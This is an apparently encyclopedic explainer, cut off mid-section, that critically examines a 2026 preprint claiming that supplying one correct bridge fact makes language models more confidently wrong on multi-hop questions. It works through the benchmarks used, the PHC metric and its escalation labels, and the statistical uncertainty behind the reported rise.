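# Anchored confabulation: confident wrong answers to multi-hop questions from partial evidence

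## What is anchored confabulation?

Anchored confabulation is a proposed failure of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on questions that require chaining several facts together. The proposal is that a model given only one of these facts gives confident wrong answers more often than a model given none. The confident errors largely go away when the model is given all the facts. The name and the main measurements come from a single-author preprint of April 2026.

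*MuSiQue* (2021), by Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, is a benchmark of chained questions, such as "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" Answering this one takes three steps: Giles died in Belfast, Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. The model answers that follow are invented to illustrate the claim. A model given the question and a few passages that don't mention where Giles died might reply that it can't be sure of the currency because the passages don't settle the place of death. If it is then told only that Giles died in Belfast, it might put Belfast in Ireland, recall that Ireland uses the euro, and answer "the euro" without hedging. If it is given the other two facts as well, it answers "pound sterling".

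The middle answer matters most because the model had more true information than before, yet it went from hedging to confidently stating something false. A current model would almost certainly know which currency Belfast uses, so the example makes the claim look stronger than it should, but a model could more easily make the same mistake about obscure people and places.

Each of the three steps is a hop, and a question that needs more than one hop is a multi-hop question. Belfast and Northern Ireland are bridge facts because each links one hop to the next. The term goes back to *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018), which uses the example of a question about when the singer and songwriter of Radiohead was born. *HotpotQA* calls Thom Yorke the "bridge entity" because you have to identify him before you can look up his birthday.

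A model can get a bridge fact from parametric memory, which is what it learned in training and stores in its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), or from the prompt, the text it receives before answering. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and puts them in the prompt. Those passages can be on topic and still omit the bridge fact. A search about Giles might return a biography that leaves out the death and an article on British banknotes, with nothing to connect them. The model can then abstain, by declining to answer or responding that the evidence does not settle the question, or it can supply the missing fact from parametric memory. Supplying it is often the right choice, since the memory is often correct. It becomes a problem when the memory is wrong and nothing in the answer indicates that.

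Models often answer when the evidence is insufficient. Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, found this in three models, which seldom recognised an unanswerable question unless the prompt raised the possibility. Anchored confabulation adds the claim that supplying one correct fact makes confident wrong answers more common. This doesn't follow from the first claim, because a model could be overconfident at every level of evidence and still become a little less so with each fact it receives. To support the added claim, an experimenter has to put the same questions to a model with and without the extra fact and find that confident wrong answers are more frequent with it.

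### Why "confabulation", and why "anchored"?

In medicine, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there. A person confabulates when they fill a gap in memory with a false account and believe it. A model answering a text question has no senses, and the way it handles a missing fact looks much more like confabulation. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue for replacing "hallucination" with "confabulation" because a more precise metaphor would help both researchers and the public understand these tools better.

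The newer metaphor also has limits. According to *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, people and models behave alike in that both fill gaps and tend towards something coherent. The mechanisms differ, because a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from statistical patterns and has no episodic memory that could have gaps.

Researchers also disagree about how much the word "confabulation" covers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* reserves it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In its example, a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a similar one, under identical instructions. This definition excludes a popular misconception that a model repeats every time. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi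 Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses the word more loosely, for answering without enough knowledge, and links the habit to training that rewards fluent answers over well-judged abstention. But in its account, too, the answers should vary from one attempt to the next.

That fits poorly with the anchored variety. If one supplied fact pushes a model towards a particular completion, its repeated answers should agree more, as the preprint's author predicts. The preprint uses "confabulation" more loosely, to mean that a model fills in a missing fact from memory and gets it wrong. A model that wrongly answered "the euro" ten times out of ten would be confabulating in this loose sense but not in the strict one.

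*Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) defends confabulation as a potential resource. It may be useful in other kinds of writing, but it doesn't help someone who asks a factual question, such as what currency a country uses.

"Anchored" refers to the supplied fact. The author proposes that a model with no confirmed step tends to hedge, whereas one confirmed step activates related material in parametric memory and the model fluently completes the rest of the chain. Psychologists use "anchoring" for the influence of a starting number, even an arbitrary one, on later estimates. Here the anchor is a true and relevant fact, which is why the claim is surprising. Calling the errors "anchored" also implies a cause, but a rise in confident errors is not by itself evidence that anchoring caused them.

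### The four benchmarks

The preprint uses 1,800 questions from the validation portions of four public benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Hops | Questions used | Source of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1 | 500 | Real Google searches |
| HotpotQA | 2 | 500 (406 bridge, 94 comparison) | Crowdworkers reading pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 2 or 4 | 300 (255 bridge, 45 comparison) | Templates and rules applied to Wikidata and Wikipedia |
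| MuSiQue | 2 to 4 | 500 (264 two-hop, 160 three-hop, 76 four-hop) | Single-hop questions joined into chains |

Natural Questions is the one-hop case. Slobodkin and colleagues describe each item as a query that someone typed into Google, paired with an article, a paragraph from that article and a short answer. One-hop questions don't need a bridge fact, so an effect that depends on a missing one shouldn't appear here.

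For HotpotQA, Yang and colleagues collected the hyperlinks in the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, showed crowdworkers pairs of linked paragraphs, and asked for questions that needed both. The linked article usually supplies the bridge. They also gathered comparison questions by drawing two entities from the same list of similar things. One example is whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more NBA teams. A comparison question has no bridge, so you can look up the two facts in either order and then compare them.

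A question written from two paragraphs may need only one of them. Trivedi and colleagues describe a HotpotQA question about a satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The intended first hop is to identify Kurt Vonnegut, but only one person in the accompanying paragraphs is known for a satirical novel, so a reader can skip that hop and still get the answer. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) reports that only 27 of 100 bridge questions, checked by hand with their accompanying paragraphs, required multi-hop reasoning. Some of the others would require it if a system had to search all of Wikipedia, where many more people fit the description. Even so, a result on HotpotQA's bridge questions is an unreliable guide to what happens on real two-hop chains.

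MuSiQue was an attempt to prevent such shortcuts, and the paper that introduced it gives a simple argument for why they matter. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If it works through every step, it answers a *k*-hop question correctly with probability at most *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. Suppose it can also skip the earlier steps and get the last one right with probability *r*. The shortcut is more accurate whenever *r* is larger than *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. At *p* = 0.8 and three hops, working through every step succeeds at most about 51% of the time, so a shortcut that works 60% of the time is more accurate. The aim was to build questions for which *r* stays below *p*<sup>*k*</sup>.

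To build the multi-hop questions, the researchers took single-hop questions from five existing datasets and joined two whenever the answer to the first was a named entity that appeared in the second. Then they trained models to answer the second question with that entity blanked out, and dropped the questions that the models could still answer. Only 26.5% of the second questions remained. They also dropped first questions that models could answer without the supporting paragraph. Crowdworkers turned each remaining chain into a single question. The finished dataset has 24,814 questions, each with 20 paragraphs of context and a list of its sub-questions and their answers. The filtering models date from 2021, and a large model from 2026 may have memorized many facts that they had not.

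The list of sub-answers makes an experiment on anchored confabulation possible, because the experimenter can paste the first sub-answer into the prompt, then the first two, and so on. But Trivedi and colleagues formally define the last sub-answer as the answer to the whole question, and they told the crowdworkers to keep the two the same. A three-hop question therefore has only two bridge facts. An experimenter who supplies all three sub-answers has written "pound sterling" into the prompt, and the model only has to copy it. The preprint's author calls this condition "near-oracle" and in places describes it as supplying three intermediate facts, which understates how much it gives away.

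Three-hop questions also come in two shapes. *ConRAG* (2026) describes the intermediate answers in the Billy Giles question as one ordered chain. Another of MuSiQue's three-hop questions asks when the first McDonald's opened in the country where Horndean is, but identifies McDonald's only as the thing that "McDonaldization" is named after. The third step needs two separate facts (McDonald's and England), and supplying the first doesn't help a model find the second. How much one fact out of three helps can therefore depend on the question's shape.

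The fourth benchmark, 2WikiMultiHopQA, was built more mechanically. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (2020) describes how its designers combined Wikipedia text with Wikidata, a structured database of facts, and generated questions from templates and logical rules. The dataset has 192,606 questions of four types, which *ConRAG* lists as comparison, inference, compositional and bridge comparison. An inference question combines two relations into one, for example by asking for someone's paternal grandfather without mentioning the father. Trivedi and colleagues think the limited set of handwritten rules makes the dataset easy for large language models.

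A hop is still not a standard unit. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, call the notion "somewhat abstract" and note that datasets differ a lot as a result. In the preprint, one table lists the 255 bridge questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA as two-hop, and another lists them as three-hop. Comparing hop counts within MuSiQue is safer than comparing them across benchmarks.

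### Where the claim comes from

The preprint is largely about an engineering problem. A simple retrieval system answers a question first, and software then either keeps that answer or passes the question to a more elaborate system built on a graph of facts. The author reports that on some kinds of question, the second system improves on the answers that sound confident, so the obvious rule of passing on questions whose answers sound unsure selects the wrong ones. The author's measure, Parametric Hallucination Confidence (PHC), scores how well a confident tone in the first answer predicts that the second system will do better, with 0.5 as chance.

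The claim about partial evidence rests mainly on one experiment in that study. On the 160 three-hop MuSiQue questions, PHC rose from 0.613 with no supplied facts to 0.656 with one, then fell as the author supplied more. The main model was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with smaller comparisons on other Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The author presents the finding as "a previously unknown calibration property of large language models", which is a broad description for something measured on 160 questions. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

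The author names Slobodkin and colleagues' work as a precursor and credits them with observing that models express higher confidence when passages are present but insufficient. Their main experiments support only the weaker claim that models often answer when they shouldn't. The researchers recorded whether a model tried to answer, not how confident the answer sounded, and they did not add evidence step by step to see whether confidence rose.

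No outside group appears to have published a replication or critique as of early December 2026. The existing repeats are the author's own and reuse much of the same setup. Repeating the central experiment would take few resources, since it needs only 640 answers (160 questions under four conditions), and the author ran the whole study from a MacBook Pro with calls to commercial models. But anyone trying it would first have to rebuild the software, because the preprint has a placeholder where the link to its code should be.

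## How is it measured?

The preprint behind the claim, Lathkar's *Anchored Confabulation* (2026), relies on a measure called Parametric Hallucination Confidence (PHC). PHC only tests a model's confidence against which of two retrieval systems scores higher, although its name suggests that it measures how confident a model is when it is wrong. The case for anchored confabulation therefore depends a lot on how often the retrieval result corresponds to the model being wrong.

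### Building the score

The two retrieval systems use the same language model but differ in what they put in its prompt. The plain system turns the question into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), finds the five passages with the closest vectors and asks the model to answer from them. The graph system also uses facts that a model extracted from the passages beforehand, such as "Belfast – located in – Northern Ireland", about 15,000 per benchmark. It starts from the people and places in the question, follows at most two links from each, and adds the facts it finds to the passages.

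Each answer then gets a token F1 score, which measures how far its words overlap with the benchmark's reference answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula:

F1 = 2 × (words in common) / (words in the answer + words in the reference answer)

Lathkar ignores capitals, punctuation and articles. If the reference answer is "pound sterling", then "the pound sterling" scores 1 and "the euro" scores 0.

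Escalating a question means passing it on to the graph system. The escalation label indicates whether this would have improved the score. It is 1 if the graph system has the higher F1 and 0 otherwise, including for ties.

The last input is a confidence score between 0 and 1 for the plain system's answer. PHC is the AUC (area under the curve) with which this confidence predicts the label. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen label-1 question has a more confident answer than a randomly chosen label-0 question, which is how *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) expresses it.

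Suppose three label-1 questions have answers with confidence 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and two label-0 questions have answers with confidence 0.8 and 0.5. Matching each label-1 answer with each label-0 answer gives six pairs. 0.9 is higher than both label-0 confidences, while 0.7 and 0.6 are each higher than only 0.5. The label-1 answer is therefore more confident in four of the six pairs, so PHC is 0.67.

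An engineer would want a value below 0.5, because then the model's answers sound less sure on the questions where the graph system does better. Lathkar calls a value above 0.5 inversion. To check that a value isn't due to chance, Lathkar shuffles the labels 5,000 times and counts how often the shuffled data give a value at least as high. This tests whether one PHC is above 0.5, but not whether one PHC is higher than another, which a claim about the effect of an extra fact requires.

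PHC also depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Adding 0.1 to all five scores in the example leaves it at 0.67. A model could therefore become more confident on every question without any change in PHC. PHC can also rise while confidence falls, as it did in one of Lathkar's comparisons, on MuSiQue's three-hop questions. Without any passages, the answers had an average confidence of 0.88 on label-1 questions and 0.87 on label-0 questions, and PHC was 0.575. With passages, the averages dropped to 0.61 and 0.52, but the gap between them widened and PHC rose to 0.702.

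### Reading confidence from wording

Lathkar uses two confidence scores, which software calculates from the wording of the answer. Neither score depends on the model's internal probabilities or on asking the model how sure it is.

Lathkar uses a lexical score for the experiments with supplied facts. It combines the frequency of hedging in an answer with the density of named entities (people, places and so on). Lathkar uses the UncertaintyDetector to decide when to escalate. It is a weighted sum of five parts, with weights Lathkar set by hand.

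| Part | Weight | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging phrases | 0.30 | "I believe", "approximately" |
| Specificity | 0.25 | The share of the answer made up of names and numbers |
| Reasoning struggle | 0.20 | "I cannot determine", "it's unclear" |
| Entity coverage | 0.15 | The share of the question's entities that the answer mentions |
| Length anomaly | 0.10 | Answers much shorter or longer than usual for the benchmark |

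In Lathkar's illustrative examples, "The university was founded in 1876" scores 0.91, although the right year is 1904. "I believe the capital might be Paris, but I'm not completely certain" scores 0.48, and it is correct. The first answer is the kind of error that anchored confabulation describes, so a score based on wording can detect it.

But wording also varies for reasons that have little to do with confidence. An answer that repeats names from the question scores higher on entity coverage. "Based on the context" counts as a sign of struggle, although a model told to answer from given passages might easily begin a correct answer that way. Lathkar acknowledges this, describing such features as measuring how a model expresses uncertainty, whether or not the uncertainty is warranted.

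The measure also isn't very stable. On the 160 three-hop MuSiQue questions, with no supplied facts, PHC is 0.702 in the escalation data and 0.613 in the supplied-facts experiment. Different scoring methods explain little of this gap. The first figure uses the UncertaintyDetector and the second uses the lexical score, but when Lathkar later rescored the answers from the supplied-facts experiment with the UncertaintyDetector, PHC was 0.616. The remaining gap of 0.086 must come from something else, such as differences between the two sets of answers. It is twice the rise that followed one supplied fact (from 0.613 to 0.656).

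Lathkar also measures the confident-error rate, which sounds closer to the claim. It is the share of wrong answers whose confidence is above 0.6. If a model gives 50 wrong answers and 20 of them score above 0.6, the rate is 40%. But the rate can rise while confident errors become rarer. If the same model improved to 25 wrong answers, 15 of them above 0.6, the rate would be 60% even though confident errors had fallen from 20 to 15.

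The preprint doesn't define what counts as "wrong" for the "confident-wrong-answer rate". It gives the rate for different numbers of hops and for different models, but not for different numbers of supplied facts. The abstract's claim that one fact increases the rate is based on the rise in PHC.

### What inversion looks like

Lathkar sorted the 500 MuSiQue questions into fifths by the confidence of the plain system's answer and calculated how often the escalation label was 1 in each fifth. The one-hop Natural Questions dataset served as a comparison.

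| Confidence of the plain system's answer | MuSiQue: label is 1 | Natural Questions: label is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 48.0% | 59.0% |
| Second fifth | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Middle fifth | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 60.0% |
| Highest fifth | 71.0% | 62.0% |

On MuSiQue, the percentages rise from top to bottom, whereas they would fall if low confidence were a good reason to escalate. The rank correlation between confidence and the label is 0.183, where 0 is no relation and 1 is a perfect one. This is weak, but with 500 questions it is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00004). On Natural Questions, the correlation is 0.044, indistinguishable from zero.

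An engineer could use this pattern to choose which questions to escalate, but the table doesn't show how many answers in each row were wrong.

### Does the label mark wrong answers?

Lathkar reads a PHC above 0.5 as meaning that the model is "more confident when its answer is wrong". That follows only if label 1 means the plain system's answer was wrong and label 0 means it was right. But the label only compares two F1 scores, so a right answer can get label 1 and a wrong answer can get label 0. Here are some invented answers to the question about the currency used where Billy Giles died. The reference answer is "pound sterling".

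| Plain system's answer (F1) | Graph system's answer (F1) | Label | Is the plain answer wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The euro (0) | Pound sterling (1) | 1 | Yes |
| The euro (0) | The US dollar (0) | 0 | Yes |
| The currency used there is the pound sterling (0.5) | Pound sterling (1) | 1 | No |
| Pound sterling (1) | Pound sterling (1) | 0 | No |

The label matches whether the answer is wrong only in the top and bottom rows. A confidently wrong answer such as "euro" gets a 0 when both systems fail, and a correct but wordy answer from the plain system gets a 1.

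Judging by the figures for MuSiQue, this happens a lot. Exact match is the share of answers that are identical to the reference answer, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. The plain system's exact match on MuSiQue is 0.012, or about 6 answers out of 500. Yet Lathkar says the plain system got the 61 three-hop questions with label 0 "correct", and at least 55 of those answers cannot be exact matches.

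This doesn't prove that the 55 are wrong, because a correct answer written as a full sentence fails exact match and also scores lower on F1. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is "Sweden", where "Sweden" scores an F1 of 1.00 and "The country is Sweden" scores 0.40 (0.50 under Lathkar's rules, which drop "the"). On a benchmark of questions about long conversations, changing only the answering instructions raised the same model's average F1 from 18.7% to 52.9%.

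The same problem seems to appear in Lathkar's data. The plain system gets no exact matches on 500 Natural Questions, while the graph system gets 10% with the same model. With plain retrieval, the small Llama-3.1-8B also gets a higher average F1 than Claude Sonnet 4.6 across the four benchmarks, at 0.292 against 0.195. I doubt greater knowledge explains Llama's higher score. It seems more likely that Sonnet wrote longer answers, or declined more often when the passages had little relevant information.

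Both systems probably failed many of the label-0 questions, and F1 gives firmer evidence of this. The plain system's average F1 on MuSiQue is 0.083, and 39.6% of the questions have label 0. Even if it scored zero on every label-1 question, its average on the label-0 questions would be only 0.083 / 0.396, or about 0.21. The graph system's average on those questions is also at most 0.21, because label 0 means it did no better than the plain system. Wordy answers are less likely to explain the graph system's low F1 there, since 26.8% of its MuSiQue answers matched the reference exactly.

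That suggests a different explanation for inversion. On the hardest questions the passages don't help, so the model hedges. The graph doesn't help either, so both systems score about zero and the label is 0. A group of these hesitant label-0 answers would raise PHC above 0.5 even if the model never made a confident error. There should be many such questions, because Lathkar notes that the graph search stops after two links and often fails on longer chains. Lathkar instead attributes the extra hedging on label-0 questions to cautious citation phrases that the model uses when the passages contain the answer. That may sometimes happen, but a model has a more obvious reason to hedge when the answer is missing. Reading the 61 answers would help considerably in showing which explanation is right.

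Santilli and colleagues worked out that random labelling errors only pull an AUC towards 0.5, while errors related to the confidence score can bias it in either direction. They tested eight measures of uncertainty against seven ways of marking answers. Answer length looked competitive under marking methods based on word overlap, but came last when a language model did the marking. Lathkar's setup could have the same problem, because length affects F1 and also feeds into the UncertaintyDetector.

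The label may also explain the poor result when the test was repeated on 200 other three-hop questions, from MuSiQue's training portion, where PHC was only 0.531 (p = 0.235). Lathkar attributes this to shorter reference answers, which averaged 1.3 words instead of 4.2, so that the label mostly depended on whether the graph system produced the exact string. This is plausible, but it means the measure can fail when the format of the reference answers changes. The preprint's tables are also inconsistent about the original 160 questions, with the share labeled 1 given as 44% in one table and 62.5% in another.

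Lathkar also defines a version of PHC in which the label is 1 if the answer is wrong. In the only experiment described in detail that uses this version, Claude Haiku answered 400 medical questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, without any passages. PHC was 0.518 on factual recall and 0.492 on questions that need several steps, and neither differs significantly from 0.5. The main experiment used a different model and different questions, and it included passages, so this result is only weak evidence against the claim. However, the preprint reports no case of inversion measured against wrong answers.

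### Measures that use correctness

A more direct test would mark every answer right or wrong, record its confidence separately, and repeat this for each number of supplied facts. The marking method must work on full sentences. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) count an answer as correct if it contains a reference answer. This accepts "The country is Sweden", but it would also accept "Sweden or Norway". Santilli and colleagues compared several marking methods with human judgments of 450 answers and found that language models used as judges agreed with people most closely.

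**Calibration error** compares confidence with accuracy. The usual version sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy of group − average confidence of group|

Suppose half of a model's answers have confidence 0.9 and 60% of them are right, while the other half have confidence 0.5 and 40% are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0.1, so the calibration error is their average, 0.2. If supplying one fact makes models overconfident, the calibration error should rise and confidence should be higher than accuracy. The formula ignores the sign of the gap, so whether confidence is higher has to be checked separately.

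Lathkar reports a calibration error of 0.107, but that figure compares confidence with the escalation label, which marks whether plain retrieval was sufficient. A confidence score based on wording also isn't a probability. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) deals with this by using the first 30% of each dataset to learn how confidence signals correspond to correct answers. For anchored confabulation, an experimenter could learn that correspondence from answers given without supplied facts, keep it fixed, and test whether answers given with one fact are less accurate than their wording suggests.

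**The error rate among answered questions** excludes questions the model declines. Suppose a model given no facts gets 30 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 50. Its error rate is 20 out of 50, or 40%. With one fact, it might get 55 right, get 30 wrong and decline 15. It gives more wrong answers than before, but its error rate falls to 35%, so its answers are more trustworthy. If it instead got 35 right, got 45 wrong and declined 20, its error rate would rise to 56%, and the fact would have made its answers less trustworthy. PHC can't distinguish between these two outcomes.

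*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses a related measure, the accuracy of the answers left after discarding the most uncertain ones. Under anchored confabulation, discarding uncertain answers should improve accuracy less once the model has one fact, because more of the errors would be in the confident answers that remain.

**Sampled agreement** means asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers match. Lathkar sampled three answers per question from GPT-4o and measured the word overlap between them. Supplying one fact raised agreement by 0.027 on label-1 questions (p = 0.069) and by 0.003 on label-0 questions. Word overlap counts two phrasings of the same answer as partial disagreement, and three refusals as agreement. The semantic entropy method avoids the first problem by grouping answers that mean the same thing. But agreement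 alone doesn't show whether the repeated answer is right.

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, avoid this problem by measuring correctness and uncertainty separately. They sampled 15 answers to each question and had a language model compare each one with the true answer. They called a question mostly correct if more than 60% of its answers were right, and mostly wrong if fewer than 40% were. They calculated uncertainty from the scores the tested model assigns to possible next tokens. They repeated this with no context, with correct context and with misleading context. Adding a condition with one correct but insufficient fact would be a good test of anchored confabulation. If the hypothesis is right, this condition should produce more questions where the model is mostly wrong and has low uncertainty.

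**Stated confidence** is a number that the model gives when asked how sure it is. It depends less on writing style and can be put on the same scale as accuracy, so a model can be described as 90% sure and right half the time. Liu and colleagues compared such numbers with correctness and found average calibration errors above 0.4 in small open models. Lathkar also asked GPT-4o to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, but again compared the ratings with the escalation label. Stated numbers can themselves be poorly calibrated, and asking for one may change how the model answers.

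The easiest test would need no new answers from a model. Lathkar saved the text of the answers from the supplied-facts experiment, so someone could mark the 640 Sonnet answers by hand and count how many were both wrong and confident when the model was given zero, one, two or three facts.

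## Does one correct fact make models more confidently wrong?

Lathkar's experiment doesn't settle whether one correct fact makes models more confidently wrong. PHC rose when the model received one correct fact, but the rise was about as large as the statistical uncertainty in each figure. When Lathkar rescored the same answers with the UncertaintyDetector, PHC fell instead. PHC could also have risen even if the model made fewer mistakes.

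### The supplied-facts experiment

Lathkar gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same 160 three-hop MuSiQue questions under four conditions. Every prompt contained the question and five retrieved passages. One condition included nothing else, and the other three added the answer to the first sub-question, the answers to the first two, or all three. For the question about Billy Giles, those answers would be "Belfast", "Northern Ireland" and "pound sterling", in that order. The standard prompt asked for a "specific and concise" answer based on the passages and didn't mention that the model could decline.

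Lathkar set the escalation labels by comparing the plain and graph systems before adding any facts, and used the same labels for all four conditions. The graph system scored higher on 99 questions (label 1) but not on the other 61 (label 0). The confidence score was the lexical one, which is based on hedging and named entities.

| Supplied facts | PHC | p-value for PHC above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.613 | 0.0080 |
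| 1 | 0.656 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.595 | 0.0204 |
| 3 | 0.536 | 0.2136 |

Lathkar calls this a causal proof and attributes the rise to anchoring. On this reading, PHC falls to near chance with three facts because the model has no gaps left to fill. Lathkar argues that if the model simply couldn't reason through three steps, PHC would have stayed high no matter how many facts it received.

A strength of the design is that it keeps the questions the same and changes only the supplied facts. Many studies instead compare easy questions with hard ones, which differ in many ways. If PHC differs between conditions by more than chance, the supplied facts are the likely cause. The remaining questions are whether it does, and whether a higher PHC would mean more confident errors.

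### Is the rise larger than chance?

The p-values don't settle this, because each one compares a single PHC with 0.5. The preprint doesn't test the difference between 0.613 and 0.656, which is strange because Lathkar does test differences between routing systems, by resampling the questions 10,000 times and recalculating the gap each time.

A few answers can produce a rise of this size. Pairing each of the 99 label-1 answers with each of the 61 label-0 answers gives 6,039 pairs, so a rise of 0.043 is a net change in about 260 pairs. Moving one label-1 answer from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top changes 61 pairs, so five such answers could account for the whole rise.

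The standard error makes this more precise. It is the typical amount by which a figure would vary if someone repeated the experiment with a different sample of similar questions. *A comparison of per sample global scaling and per gene normalization methods*, a study of gene-expression data, uses Hanley and McNeil's formula for the standard error of an AUC. If A is the AUC and n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the two groups, then:

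SE = √( [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁ × n₀) )

Q₁ is A / (2 − A), which approximates the chance that two random label-1 answers are both more confident than a random label-0 answer. Q₂ is 2A² / (1 + A), which approximates the chance that a random label-1 answer is more confident than two random label-0 answers. With no supplied facts, A is 0.613, so Q₁ is 0.442 and Q₂ is 0.466. This gives:

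SE = √( [0.237 + 6.49 + 5.41] / 6,039 ) = 0.045

With one supplied fact, the standard error is 0.043, the same size as the rise.

The uncertainty in the rise itself also depends on pairing. Because both conditions use the same questions, some of the luck in the choice of questions affects both PHC values and cancels out when you subtract one from the other. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* gives the formula:

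variance of the difference = variance₁ + variance₂ − 2 × covariance

The variance is the square of the standard error, and the covariance is larger when the two PHC values tend to vary together. Lathkar doesn't report the covariance, so the table shows what the result would be at different correlations.

| Correlation between the two PHC values | Standard error of the rise | 95% interval for the rise |
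|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.062 | −0.08 to 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.044 | −0.04 to 0.13 |
| 0.8 | 0.028 | −0.01 to 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.020 | 0.00 to 0.08 |

The rise passes the usual 5% significance test only if the correlation is about 0.88 or higher. The true correlation is probably positive, since the questions and passages are the same. But it is likely to be lower the more a supplied fact changes the answers, and the hypothesis is that one fact changes them quite a lot. The best estimate is a small rise, but the data are also compatible with no rise.

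Anyone with the saved answers could replace this estimate with a proper interval. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) calculated one to test whether averaging several confidence signals improved AUC. For a Claude Sonnet model, the 95% interval for the change was −0.089 to 0.063, so the data could not show whether averaging helped or hurt.

### The same answers, scored differently

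Lathkar later rescored the saved answers with the UncertaintyDetector, so any difference between the two rows below comes from the scoring.

| Confidence score | No facts | One fact | Two facts | Three facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | 0.613 | 0.656 | 0.595 | 0.536 |
| UncertaintyDetector | 0.616 | 0.589 | 0.492 | 0.551 |

PHC starts out almost the same under both scores, but with one fact it rises under the first and falls under the second. The fall of 0.027 is also well within the range of chance. Still, a claim that one fact makes a model more confidently wrong shouldn't depend on which of two similar methods the experimenter used to count hedges and names.

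To explain the fall, Lathkar splits the UncertaintyDetector scores by label. With one fact, average confidence rose from 0.803 to 0.825 on label-1 questions and from 0.773 to 0.798 on label-0 questions. Lathkar suggests that Sonnet has enough knowledge for one fact to help it both reason correctly and confabulate, so its confidence rises about equally in both groups.

That might explain why PHC didn't rise under the UncertaintyDetector, but not why it rose under the lexical score. Both scores were applied to the same answers, so the difference must come from what they count. It may come from names, because the first supplied fact in a MuSiQue question will usually be a name. "Giles died in Belfast, so the currency is the euro" contains more names than "the currency is the euro", so it can get a higher lexical score for confidence even if the model is no surer. If the model repeated the supplied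 name more often on label-1 questions, lexical PHC would rise. Deleting the supplied names from the answers and scoring them again could test this.

Lathkar also writes that the rise with one fact appears in three of four combinations of model and score, but the preprint's table shows it in only two: Sonnet with the lexical score and the smaller Claude Haiku with the UncertaintyDetector.

The split by label gives some support to the "more confident" half of the claim. Sonnet sounded slightly more confident when given one fact, by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But we would expect a model with more information to sound more confident, and the increase doesn't show whether Sonnet became more confident in its wrong answers.

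### PHC can rise when errors fall

Suppose the plain system gets a question wrong and the graph system gets it right, so the label is 1. The model then receives one fact, works out the right answer and stops hedging. The label is still 1 because Lathkar fixed it before supplying any facts, so PHC counts a confident correct answer the same way as a confident wrong one.

The five-answer example used to explain PHC shows the effect if we assume, as Lathkar does, that label-1 answers start out wrong and label-0 answers start out right. One fact then corrects the label-1 answer that had confidence 0.7, and its confidence rises to 0.85.

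| Supplied facts | Confidence, label 1 | Confidence, label 0 | PHC | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.5 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.9, 0.85, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.5 | 5/6 = 0.83 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.50 | 0 |

The model is now more confident in the corrected answer than in both label-0 answers, instead of just one of them, so PHC rises even though the model makes one fewer mistake. With three facts, the model answers every question correctly with equal confidence. An AUC counts ties as half, so PHC is 0.5. The model improves steadily, but PHC rises and then falls, as it did in the experiment.

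There is good reason to expect this on real questions. The graph system adds facts to the prompt, and label 1 marks the questions where its answer scored higher, so extra facts are most likely to help on those questions. On many label-0 questions, the graph's facts made no difference, perhaps because the chain was too long for its search. One supplied fact should therefore produce more new correct answers among the label-1 questions, which raises PHC. As the model receives more facts, the label-0 questions become answerable too, and PHC falls again.

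The preprint doesn't report accuracy for each number of supplied facts, which would help separate this explanation from anchoring. A correct first step probably helps Sonnet reach the right answer at least sometimes. The nearly equal gains in average confidence count against both explanations, since both imply that confidence should rise more on label-1 questions.

PHC can also miss a real effect. If one fact caused just as many confident errors on label-0 questions as on label-1 questions, PHC might not change. Whether PHC rises, falls or stays flat, it is therefore weak evidence for or against anchored confabulation.

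### Three facts give away the answer

The fall from 0.656 with one fact to 0.536 with three is more likely to be real than the rise. If the correlation between the two values is 0.5, the fall is about 2.7 standard errors. Lathkar takes the fall as proof that missing facts, rather than an inability to reason, cause the confident errors.

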